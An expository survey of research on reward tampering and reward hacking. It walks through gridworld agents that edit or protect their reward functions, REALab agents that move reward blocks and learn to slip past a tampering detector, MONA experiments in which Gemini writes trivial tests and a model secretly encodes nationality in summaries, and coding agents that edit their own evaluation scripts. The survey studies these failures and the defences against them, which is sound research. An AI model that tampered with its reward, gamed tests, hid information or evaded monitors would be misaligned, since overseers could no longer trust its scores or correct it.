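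The other type, TI-ignoring, plans as though it will choose all its later actions by the present reward function, even if the function changes. It scores avoiding the user and passing the user at 2 each, apart from any difference in walking time. The user stands on the direct route out of the starting square, so the agent has no reason to take a detour. It steps onto the user's square, the user corrects the parameters, and from the next step on the agent scores its plans by the corrected function and fetches the diamond. In its diagram, no path leads from the later parameters to the rewards it is maximising. The claim that it has no incentive to influence those parameters needs only the first and third assumptions, because the agent plans as if it would never observe the later functions.

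If each agent completes its plan, the rewards per step at the end are as follows.

| Agent | Final parameters (diamond, rock) | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, considering changes | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignoring changes | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The observed rewards rank the agents in the wrong order, with the only useful agent last. The agent that protects its reward function earns even less intended reward than the one that tampers, because the function it protects is wrong.

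The third agent did well partly because of the grid's layout. An agent with no incentive to influence its reward function also has no incentive to seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks until someone came to it. It also has no reason to guard the parameters, so it might flip one by accident if the square that flips it lay on its shortest route. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the two types of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

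### From idealised planners to learning algorithms

These agents are perfect planners, and the algorithms people use in practice may not behave like them. Langlois and Everitt (2021) provide some evidence from a related problem. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, they studied what a learning agent does when something overrides its choices, such as a supervisor who stops a robot from driving off the road.

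The answer turns on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action.

The maximum in the Q-learning target runs over all the actions the agent could choose next, so the target is the same whether or not a supervisor then overrides the choice. Langlois and Everitt proved that the policy that solves the Q-learning equations is optimal for a world without overrides. With Sarsa, the result depends on which next action, a′, the update uses. If a′ is the action that was executed, the estimates include the supervisor's effect, and the agent can learn to avoid situations where overrides reduce its reward. If the algorithm draws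 a′ from the policy instead, the agent ignores the supervisor, as with Q-learning. Methods that keep whichever policy collected the most reward, such as evolution strategies, can also favour actions that avoid triggering an override.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) finds the same contrast by calculating a corrective reward, an extra reward that makes up for a change of policy partway through. Sarsa needs it to learn the right values, while for Q-learning it is zero.

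On this basis, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function and that some forms of Sarsa may take them into account. But overriding an action is different from editing the reward function. The Q-learning target still contains the observed reward r, so an agent that gets higher rewards after flipping a parameter learns to flip it. The design therefore requires the agent to score its experience with the current reward function as well as ignore later changes.

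Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built that second half into neural networks. In their version of the gridworld, each diamond in the goal area earns +1 per step and each rock −1, until the agent presses a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks to +10. The agent first practises in a copy of the world without the switch and learns a model of the reward there. It then moves to the full world, where a check runs whenever an observed reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction:

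1. The program trains two copies of the agent for several thousand updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies from the start of the task and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, which it holds fixed for the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

An ordinary deep Q-learning agent learned to exploit the switch. Over ten runs, the agent with the check performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The copies have to start from the beginning of the task because a rock in the goal area cannot be pushed out again. When the team compared the copies from that point on, the result was always the same.

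In a control experiment, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after practice, dropped the check and let the agent learn from everything. This simpler agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. The check mattered in a different gridworld, where the frozen model was inaccurate and performance collapsed without it. For rocks and diamonds, the experiment therefore supports the basic idea of scoring new experience by an earlier reward function, but the check's comparison of futures adds little.

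The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the original problem. Its agent learns the right goal during practice and then has to keep it, whereas Everitt and colleagues' agent starts with the wrong goal and needs correction. A check that rejects anything that would lower the score, as judged by current values, resembles the agent that considers changes. Opryshko and colleagues themselves warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

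### Learning what the user intends

An agent that is indifferent to correction cannot prepare for it. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe two designs in which the agent expects to learn more about its task and plans accordingly.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it doesn't know, and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. Flipping a parameter square doesn't help, because it doesn't change what the user wants. Visiting the user, however, can raise the expected reward. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks and not diamonds, or diamonds and not rocks. Without more information, every plan has an expected reward of 0. Gathering both rocks, for instance, yields 2 or −2 with equal probability. If the agent asks first, it can gather two rocks if the user wants rocks and the diamond if the user wants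 diamonds, for an expected reward of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The agent therefore goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's answers are trustworthy.

A programmer can easily break this design by having the agent score all plans by its current best guess about the reward function. In the example, the two candidate functions average to 0 for every object, so visiting the user appears worthless and the agent goes back to ignoring changes. To avoid this, the agent has to work out what it would have learned by the end of each imagined future.

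The weak point of direct learning is the rule that connects evidence to users' wishes. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal is to assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want. But evidence that the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption. If the rule is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a correction it should accept.

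With the counterfactual design, the designer doesn't have to specify that rule by hand. The designer picks a simple, safe policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that *would* have been in force if it had followed that policy from the start. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the parameters would then reward diamonds, so it fetches the diamond, whatever the real parameters are. If the real parameters still reward rocks, the agent accepts an observed reward of −1 to get an intended reward of 1. The design depends on the agent being able to learn how the user responds, and on those responses working the same way in the imagined course of events as in the real one.

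Neither design removes every incentive to influence the user. Either agent may still benefit from information and might get it by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation. Both designs can also require a lot of computation.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Everitt and colleagues group direct learning and the counterfactual design under the term "uninfluenceable", which comes from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. That paper starts from the learning process instead of the agent's diagram. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the history h of everything the agent has done and seen. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from beliefs about the environment μ:

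P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over possible environments. The environment settles which function is right, and the agent's actions can only help to reveal it.

A weaker property is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the agent expects the same reward function, on average, whatever policy it follows. This is close to the condition that kept the sandwich-delivering drone from shifting its own beliefs with a forged message. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced, as in the following chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward function is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Either way it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable.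 But the agent gains by pressing the button, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these properties in a small gridworld. A robot must ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The first parent the robot asks determines its reward function, and until then it gives the two careers equal weight. The researchers count the mother's answer as correct and compare an ordinary learner with a counterfactual agent that pursues whichever career the mother would have told it to.

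When the ordinary learner already knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it still walked to the mother and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money and got 9.9. The ordinary learner learned nothing from the walk, but its rule scored it by the banker's reward function only after it had heard the mother's answer.

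When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner never asked either of them. It took the money and valued this at 4.9, because it still counted half of the banker's reward. The correct reward function gave the result a value of −0.1. The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope instead.

In the third case, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the process was unriggable but still open to influence. The ordinary learner asked the father, who was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Because the parents disagreed half the time, its true average was 2.45. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and averaged 5.0.

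By these definitions, ordinary updating in the rocks-and-diamonds world is riggable, since the agent's route decides whether its final function rewards rocks or diamonds. Everitt and colleagues count a design as a solution if it gives the agent no reason to interfere. Their change-ignoring agent passes that test even though its actions determine which function it ends up with. It fails the standard of Armstrong and colleagues, who require that interference be impossible.

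Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a process that meets the stricter standard of uninfluenceability has to be right from the start. A counterfactual agent, for example, may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. This could easily happen when a user objects to something the agent has just done. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that someone will replace that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can swap in a process that just returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent the swap.

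### Fake diamonds on the camera

None of this stops an agent from feeding false information to an unaltered reward function. In a second version of the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues give the agent a camera that shows only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to the camera lens, and trying to add a fifth one clears them all. A standard agent does best by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, which makes this a small-scale version of the delusion box.

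The diagram has a path from the action, through the relation between world and camera image, to the reward. Another path discourages tampering, because the agent uses the same camera to find its way, and covering the lens makes it harder to do anything else. This deterrent would disappear if the reward function had its own camera.

One remedy is to have the reward function take the whole history of actions and observations as input. If some fixed sequence of behaviour reliably completes the task, a reward function can reward only that sequence. In the example, it would reward an agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. This proves that a solution exists, but it isn't practical, because anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the behaviour directly. It also doesn't protect the function itself, because once the agent replaces the function, the original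 can no longer withhold reward.

The other remedy is Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. It suits the camera example because the agent can clear the fakes and see the real squares again. Training a model to predict future views therefore encourages it to track where the real diamond is, and a reward function computed from the model's beliefs can then give reward for the real diamond.

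Everitt and colleagues found a problem similar to the earlier one with changing reward functions. Suppose that a model stores 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and that after further training it stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the pair would now encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers such changes may have an incentive to resist learning so that its model stays the same. An agent that ignores them has no such incentive, provided the model is private and the reward function stays fixed. The reward function still has to interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs are also limited to what the agent's history reveals.

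An experiment by Opryshko and colleagues supports this. In their tomato-watering world, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their check prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model that tracked the true state of the garden. Because they supplied that model, the result shows what accurate beliefs would achieve but not how an agent might acquire them.

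### What the designs leave open

Most of these results depend on the reward function, or the data that trains it, being private, which is hard to ensure for a system that deals with people and other programs. If others can inspect an agent's reward function and adjust their behaviour to it, the agent may gain by editing the function to look more cooperative, however it scores future outcomes.

The analysis also assumes online learning, in which the agent learns as it acts, in the same world that computes its rewards. Many systems instead gather data and learn from it in separate phases. Everitt and colleagues expect much of their account to carry over to these systems but have not worked this out. They analyze the objective that a design sets and do not address whether a network trained on that objective would come to pursue it.

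Even a complete solution to tampering would not fix a badly specified goal. If the user in the gridworld mistakenly set the parameters to reward rocks, the agent that ignores changes would gather rocks. Such mistakes remain common. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of classic safety gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. Without training on these tasks, the models earned high observed rewards while doing poorly on the hidden objectives. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap.

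The user in the gridworld always wants diamonds, but real preferences change, and an agent can change them, for example by persuading the user that rocks are better. The agent would not have altered the reward function or its inputs, and the user would sincerely approve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of serving a user well when the user's preferences can change. Each definition either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

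## A simulated world where the reward is a movable object

Everitt and colleagues' gridworld analysis concerned perfect planners. In 2020, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built a simulated world called REALab to study what neural networks learn when they can interfere with their own reward. They introduced it together with decoupled approval, a training method that, under certain assumptions, removes the advantage of tampering even if nobody notices the tampering.

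### A reward made of two blocks

In REALab, an agent with a first-person view moves around a three-dimensional room and collects apples. Most simulations pass the reward directly to the learning algorithm, but REALab writes it to a register, a pair of blocks in the same room whose distance apart encodes the number. The algorithm reads the reward from these blocks. The agent can push, carry or throw them, which may change the number the algorithm reads. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading, while moving the other block corrupts only the next one.

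The agent can therefore use its actions to change the observed reward before it reaches the learning algorithm, but it can't edit the program that computes the reward. Researchers can measure the tampering by comparing the number the program writes with the number the learning algorithm reads.

The mathematical model behind REALab is the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use to analyse learning algorithms. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward that always reaches the learner intact. The corrupt-feedback version adds a question and an unreliable answer. In state s, the agent sends the user a query k, and the user's true feedback is δ(s, k). The agent's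 action meanwhile moves the world to a new state s′, and what the agent observes is

c(s′, k, δ(s, k)),

where c is the corruption function. Ordinary reward learning is the special case in which the query is always the action just taken and the user answers with its reward.

If c can be anything at all, learning is impossible. For example, a corruption that always replaces the feedback with the same constant leaves nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that each state shifts every answer by a fixed amount, whatever the question:

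c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′).

A button that adds points to the agent's score fits this description, and so does a personal assistant that makes its user more generous with ratings in general. An assistant that persuades its user to like one kind of behaviour does not fit, because the effect depends on which behaviour the user is rating.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupled approval changes ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the supervisor gives approval instead of reward, scoring how good an action is with its long-term consequences taken into account. Because the score already covers the future, the algorithm maximises only the next approval. This removes the reason to prepare for later tampering, as short-sightedness would in the gridworld, but not the reason to corrupt the next score.

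The second change deals with that remaining problem. Imagine a supervisor who reads each proposed action and scores it before the agent carries it out. The action cannot corrupt its own score, because the score comes first, but the supervisor has to answer before every step. Decoupled approval achieves something similar without the wait:

1. In state s, the program draws an action a from the policy.
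2. It draws a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
3. The agent takes action a, and the world moves to state s′.
4. The supervisor scores k, and the learning algorithm receives the possibly corrupted score d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. The algorithm makes k more or less probable according to d. It does not use d to judge a.

In symbols, the last step changes the policy's weights θ by α d ∇log π(k | s), where α sets the size of the step. To see what this does on average, split d into its two parts:

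E[d ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)].

The corruption c(s′) depends on the action a, which helped to produce s′, but not on the query k. Since the program drew a and k independently, the second average is a product:

E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second factor is always zero, as in the earlier calculation for the summariser's penalty, so the corruption cancels however large it is. The expected update is the one the agent would get from true approval. If the query were always the action taken, the average would not split into a product, and a tampering action would get credit for the points it added.

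### Work and tamper

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Work" earns an approval of 1. "Tamper" earns 0 but adds 10 to the register's reading. The policy chooses each action half the time, so the four combinations of action and query are equally likely.

| Action taken | Query | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

With coupled feedback, the query is always about the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur. Working gets feedback of 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled feedback, queries about working average (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and queries about tampering average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The difference of 1 equals the true difference in approval, so training reinforces working.

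The result does not depend on the policy starting out balanced. If the agent tampers 90% of the time, the averages rise to 10 and 9, which still differ by 1. But a single reading can be anywhere from 0 to 11, so the agent may need many samples to detect that difference. Corruption no longer pushes learning in the wrong direction, though it still adds noise.

Uesato and colleagues simulated this example and found that the method can fail in Q-learning. The action and the query are independent under any given policy, but the policy changes over time. When the value estimates favour tampering, the agent often tampers and often asks about tampering, so the inflated readings are mostly used to update the estimate for tampering. If the estimates switch to favour work, the agent mostly works and asks about work, so the readings are no longer inflated and the estimate for work drops again.

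The remedy is to divide each update by the probability of its query, so that rare queries count for more. In 98 of 100 runs with random initial estimates, the corrected algorithm favoured work on more than 80% of steps. Without the correction, this happened in 15% of runs, and with coupled feedback it never happened. The policy-gradient version described above needs no correction and succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. In the other five, the starting point was so unfavourable that the agent never explored enough.

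The two decoupled Q-learners received the same approval function but often ended up with opposite policies. Knowing the objective is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will tamper, so Uesato and colleagues analyse the updates themselves. Langlois and Everitt similarly found that Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to a supervisor's overrides.

A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each, in which the possible corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the supervisor's own true return in every world, while the coupled version did so in 35% of them.

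### Apples behind a locked door

The main REALab experiment uses a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first and then fetch the large one.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number written to the register and the number read from it ever differed by more than 10. They measured performance by the true return, the total value of the apples collected.

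| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a trained tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent learned to move the blocks and almost stopped collecting apples. The agent with secure reward received its reward directly, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. Its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from accidents, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple. The agent trained with decoupled approval matched this rate.

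Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing long-term reward with short-sighted approval, which lowered it from 78% to 18%. Decoupling lowered it further, to 6%. Agents trained on coupled approval mostly gathered apples and didn't go out of their way to reach a register, but if they came across one, they threw or carried its blocks and then went back to the apples. Decoupling therefore matters more when the normal route to the goal often passes an opportunity to tamper.

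The Q-learning versions followed the same pattern with worse results. Tampering fell from 26% with coupled approval to 12% with decoupled approval, and return rose from 9.5 to 11.9. Without the correction for rare queries, the decoupled agent tampered in 19% of episodes.

These figures are averages over only two training runs per agent, with 5,000 test episodes each. The researchers report that tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs for most agents, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart. Standard agents varied by 20% across three runs, so the difference between 78% and 84% is not enough to conclude that the detector made things worse.

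### Why the detector failed

The detector was a neural network that learned to recognise tampering from labelled recordings of tampering and non-tampering agents. During training, the program subtracted a penalty based on the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%.

Initially, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent whose behaviour it had not seen. It never interrupted the agent with secure reward, and adding the penalty to that agent's training reduced its accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. But an agent that trained against the detector with an unprotected reward eventually found a different way of moving the blocks, which the detector did not recognise, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

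Tests on existing agents did not reveal this, because none of those agents had learned under pressure to avoid detection. Uesato and colleagues note that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent. They also suggest combining detection with decoupled approval, so that an agent gains nothing from tampering that escapes the detector.

### Where the approval came from

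Instead of a person, the researchers used as the supervisor the network that estimated action values for the agent with secure reward. Its approval for an action was the estimated value of that action minus the average over all actions. The researchers therefore first solved the task with a reward that could not be corrupted, then used the solution to train agents whose feedback could be corrupted. The experiment shows that agents can learn from good approval even when the channel that delivers it can be corrupted, but it doesn't show how to get good approval for a task that nobody has solved.

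The synthetic supervisor also made the test harder because it was not designed to disapprove of tampering. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the researchers trained the supervisor to avoid tampering. Standard agents tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents did so in 1% to 3%, and decoupling gave no visible benefit. When the supervisor did not account for tampering, it tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling protects the approval on its way to the agent but cannot correct approval that favours tampering.

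The amount of feedback required is another obstacle. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. Uesato and colleagues point to other methods that trained agents on Atari bowling and simple Minecraft levels with less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those experiments did not use decoupling.

### Corruption that depends on the question

The cancellation works only if corruption affects all queries in the same way. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The clearest violation is what they call a self-aggrandizing action, which raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself.

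In a variant of the example, the agent tampers with probability q, and tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. Queries about work now always return a reward of 1, while queries about tampering return 10q on average. At q = ½, tampering averages 5 against 1 for work, so even decoupled feedback teaches the agent to tamper. Training still favours work only when q is below 0.1.

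Decoupling still helps somewhat, because with coupled feedback the comparison would be 1 against 10 no matter how rarely the agent tampered. With decoupling, an agent will tend to tamper less if its rate of tampering is below some threshold and more if it is above. This fits Uesato and colleagues' conjecture that the method may keep working under weaker assumptions if self-aggrandizing actions are improbable enough at each step. They suspect that the assumption fails in REALab, but decoupled approval worked there anyway.

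Other violations do less damage. Suppose tampering sets the reading to 10, whatever the query. At q = ½, queries about work average (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 and queries about tampering average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The difference has halved but still favours work. It disappears only if the agent always tampers.

The form of the feedback matters too. The researchers trained other agents to imitate a demonstrator. The register stored the number of the action the demonstrator would take, so a constant shift in the distance between the blocks turned one action into another. These agents did much worse than with secure feedback. A constant shift is harmless for approval scores only because the algorithm depends on the differences between them.

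### The supervisor has to see ahead

A supervisor can give reward after seeing an action's results. For example, an employer who doesn't know whether an email to a customer was a good idea can wait to see whether the customer places an order. Approval requires judging the email itself, so the supervisor has to predict what the agent would otherwise learn from experience. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor often scores an action that the agent did not take, and so never sees its consequences.

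The difficulty depends on what counts as an action. Hardly anyone can judge whether a particular voltage in a robot's motor is a good idea, but many people can judge whether the robot should go to the kitchen. Uesato and colleagues expect practical systems to use such high-level actions. But one such action can set off a long series of movements, some of which may tamper with the feedback. Short-sightedness therefore protects least when actions are easiest to approve, and decoupling may be most necessary in those cases.

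Current-reward-function optimisation, the gridworld design that scores imagined futures with the present reward function, needs no such foresight from the supervisor, but it does need a world model good enough to plan with. Decoupled approval is easier to add to existing learning algorithms because the program only has to sample a second action and send it to the supervisor.

### Short-sighted training for language models

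The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* applied approval and short-sighted optimisation to language models, but without the independent query. The model gets feedback on the action it takes, so any protection has to come from the short horizon and the quality of the approval. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, one of the researchers named Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents and Uesato's work on decoupled approval among *MONA*'s sources.

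In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first step credit for success in the second, and Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if every test expects the answer 0, a program that always returns 0 passes.

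The short-sighted version used the same scores but credited each step only with its own score. Its observed reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The team repeated the training ten times with each method.

Filan asked why the short-sighted model would write thorough tests at all, since trivial ones can be just as correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave somewhat higher scores to comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. The short horizon removed the reward for making the tests easy, but it didn't create a reward for making them thorough. The higher scores were not enough on their own, because ordinary training used the same scoring model and still produced trivial tests.

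The method also does not stop a model from cheating within one step. In the second step, some models wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. These models behaved much like the REALab agents that moved the blocks when they happened to pass them. Decoupling tries to prevent this kind of cheating.

### Approval that contains the outcome

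A second experiment in *MONA* shows how easily the protection can disappear. The model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The team constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to secretly encode the nationality in its summaries and use it in its decisions, but the short-sighted model did not.

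The team then scored each summary by the reward from the decision that a frozen model made after reading it. Although training was still short-sighted, the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably, and the frozen model's decisions shifted with the tone. The short horizon did not prevent this because the score for the first step now included the reward from the second.

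*MONA* therefore ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the most cautious, the supervisor asks whether the action would help if the supervisor had to finish the task personally. A less restrictive version asks how useful the action looks if the agent continues. In the least cautious, the supervisor lets the agent finish and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Methods such as prediction markets fall in between, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without ever mentioning how the agent would get it.

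Filan raised a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the supervisor judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the book would be propaganda that the supervisor ends up liking, the supervisor may approve the first paragraph for that reason. Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under short-sighted training, but thought that training was much less likely to find it. Filan argued that the danger arises when a supervisor can foresee that a plan will appear to succeed but not that it will do so by improper means. A supervisor who foresees neither has no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but plausible for a prediction market.

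This caution prevents an agent from learning a strategy whose value its supervisor fails to recognise. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan thought the example overstated the drawback, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often evaluate ideas they would not have had themselves, so an agent trained on approval may still surpass its supervisor.

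### Learning the approval

If people cannot score every action, a second network must learn to score actions for them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a small gridworld from the original project. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

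In the data the original team released, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes. Agents given short-sighted training with perfect approval never exploited it, and they completed the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted exploitation. The best agent trained this way never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

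That agent trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would produce a useful agent or bring the exploitation back. The classifiers also learned from examples of exploitation, so unlike the REALab supervisor, they had some information about what to disapprove of.

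### From single replies to long tasks

Lindner told Filan that ordinary training on human feedback is already "kind of MONA", since developers typically optimise a chatbot for one response at a time. MONA would make more difference for agents that work for hours. A developer might let an agent work for an hour and score its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Lindner would make the interval as long as possible without giving the model time to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not reverse.

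Wang and colleagues include *MONA* among the remedies for deceptive behaviour by agents in their 2026 survey, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from small, artificial tasks. The original paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first. Lindner said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not managed them, partly because the language models available when the project began explored too poorly for this kind of training. The programming task, in particular, does not match how a company would train a coding agent.

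## Coding agents with access to their own scoring script

A language-model agent that does machine-learning engineering edits a program, trains a model with it, runs an evaluation script and uses the score to decide what to try next. The code, the test data and the script often sit in one folder that the agent can edit, much as the gridworld agent can edit its reward function. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often agents use this access to inflate their scores and which restrictions prevent it.

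### Two ways to compromise a test

Each task folder contains a training script, an evaluation script, a reference script that computes the same score, and data divided into training, validation and test sets. Every run starts in a fresh copy of the folder. The agent proposes edits, and a separate program called the runner applies them, trains the model and evaluates it. Each run produces a reported score, which normally comes from the evaluation script as the agent left it, and a "true" score from the reference script.

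Evaluator tampering means changing the code that computes or reports the score. To detect it, the benchmark compares a hash of the evaluation script (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) with the hash of the original script. It also compares the reported score with the true one.

Train/test leakage occurs when the training procedure reads the test data or a file that reveals the test answers. A model trained on those answers can score well without learning anything that works on new data. The benchmark detects leakage by logging every file the program opens during training and checking each file's location against a list for that task.

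Editing the evaluator is reward function tampering. Leakage is closer to gaming, because the script and test data are unchanged and the score is still an accurate count of correct answers, but it no longer measures what the designer intended.

A mismatch between the reported and true scores counts as a compromise only if the hash or the file log supports it. Atinafu and Cohen included a control agent that made no edits, and its reported and true scores still differed in 11 of 240 runs in unrestricted folders. They label such cases inconclusive, so none of the control agent's runs were wrongly counted as compromises.

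### What each restriction blocks

The benchmark's three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small photographs, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents used two open models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and a version of Qwen (7 billion).

Atinafu and Cohen compared four access regimes, which apply neither, one or both of two restrictions. The first restriction, evaluator locking, computes the score with a clean copy of the evaluation script stored elsewhere. The agent can still edit the copy in its folder, but its edits don't affect the score. The second restriction blocks any attempt to open test files during training.

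To test the restrictions, the researchers wrote an attack program that tried both compromises in every run. They also prompted two versions of an ordinary agent to improve the score, with no mention of tampering or test data. The table gives the share of runs in which each compromise succeeded.

| Access regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Unprompted compromise of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
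| No restrictions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test files blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both restrictions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted figures come from 120 runs per regime with each model, and the two models gave identical results. The researchers wrote the attacks, so these figures measure the defences, not the models' own tendencies. Each restriction stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other, so a developer who locks only the evaluator may still get a worthless score.

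### What the agents did unprompted

When the agents had no script to follow, they never opened a test file during training. But in half of the runs, they proposed changing the evaluation script or how the score was computed or reported. Where these changes could affect the result, reported scores were often well above the true ones.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret. It pools two versions of the agent, with 240 runs per regime for each model, and Atinafu and Cohen do not report them separately. If one version always edited the evaluator and the other never did, the figure would be exactly 50%. They also count any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so a clumsy repair counts the same as a deliberate effort to inflate the score, and the edits alone don't show that the models were pursuing reward. An agent in an unrestricted folder could also edit the reference script, so the "true"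 score is fully reliable only when the runner uses copies kept outside that folder.

Both models are also tiny compared with those companies use for such work in late 2026. The experiment shows that unprompted tampering happens and that evaluator locking makes it ineffective, but its rates do not apply to current systems.

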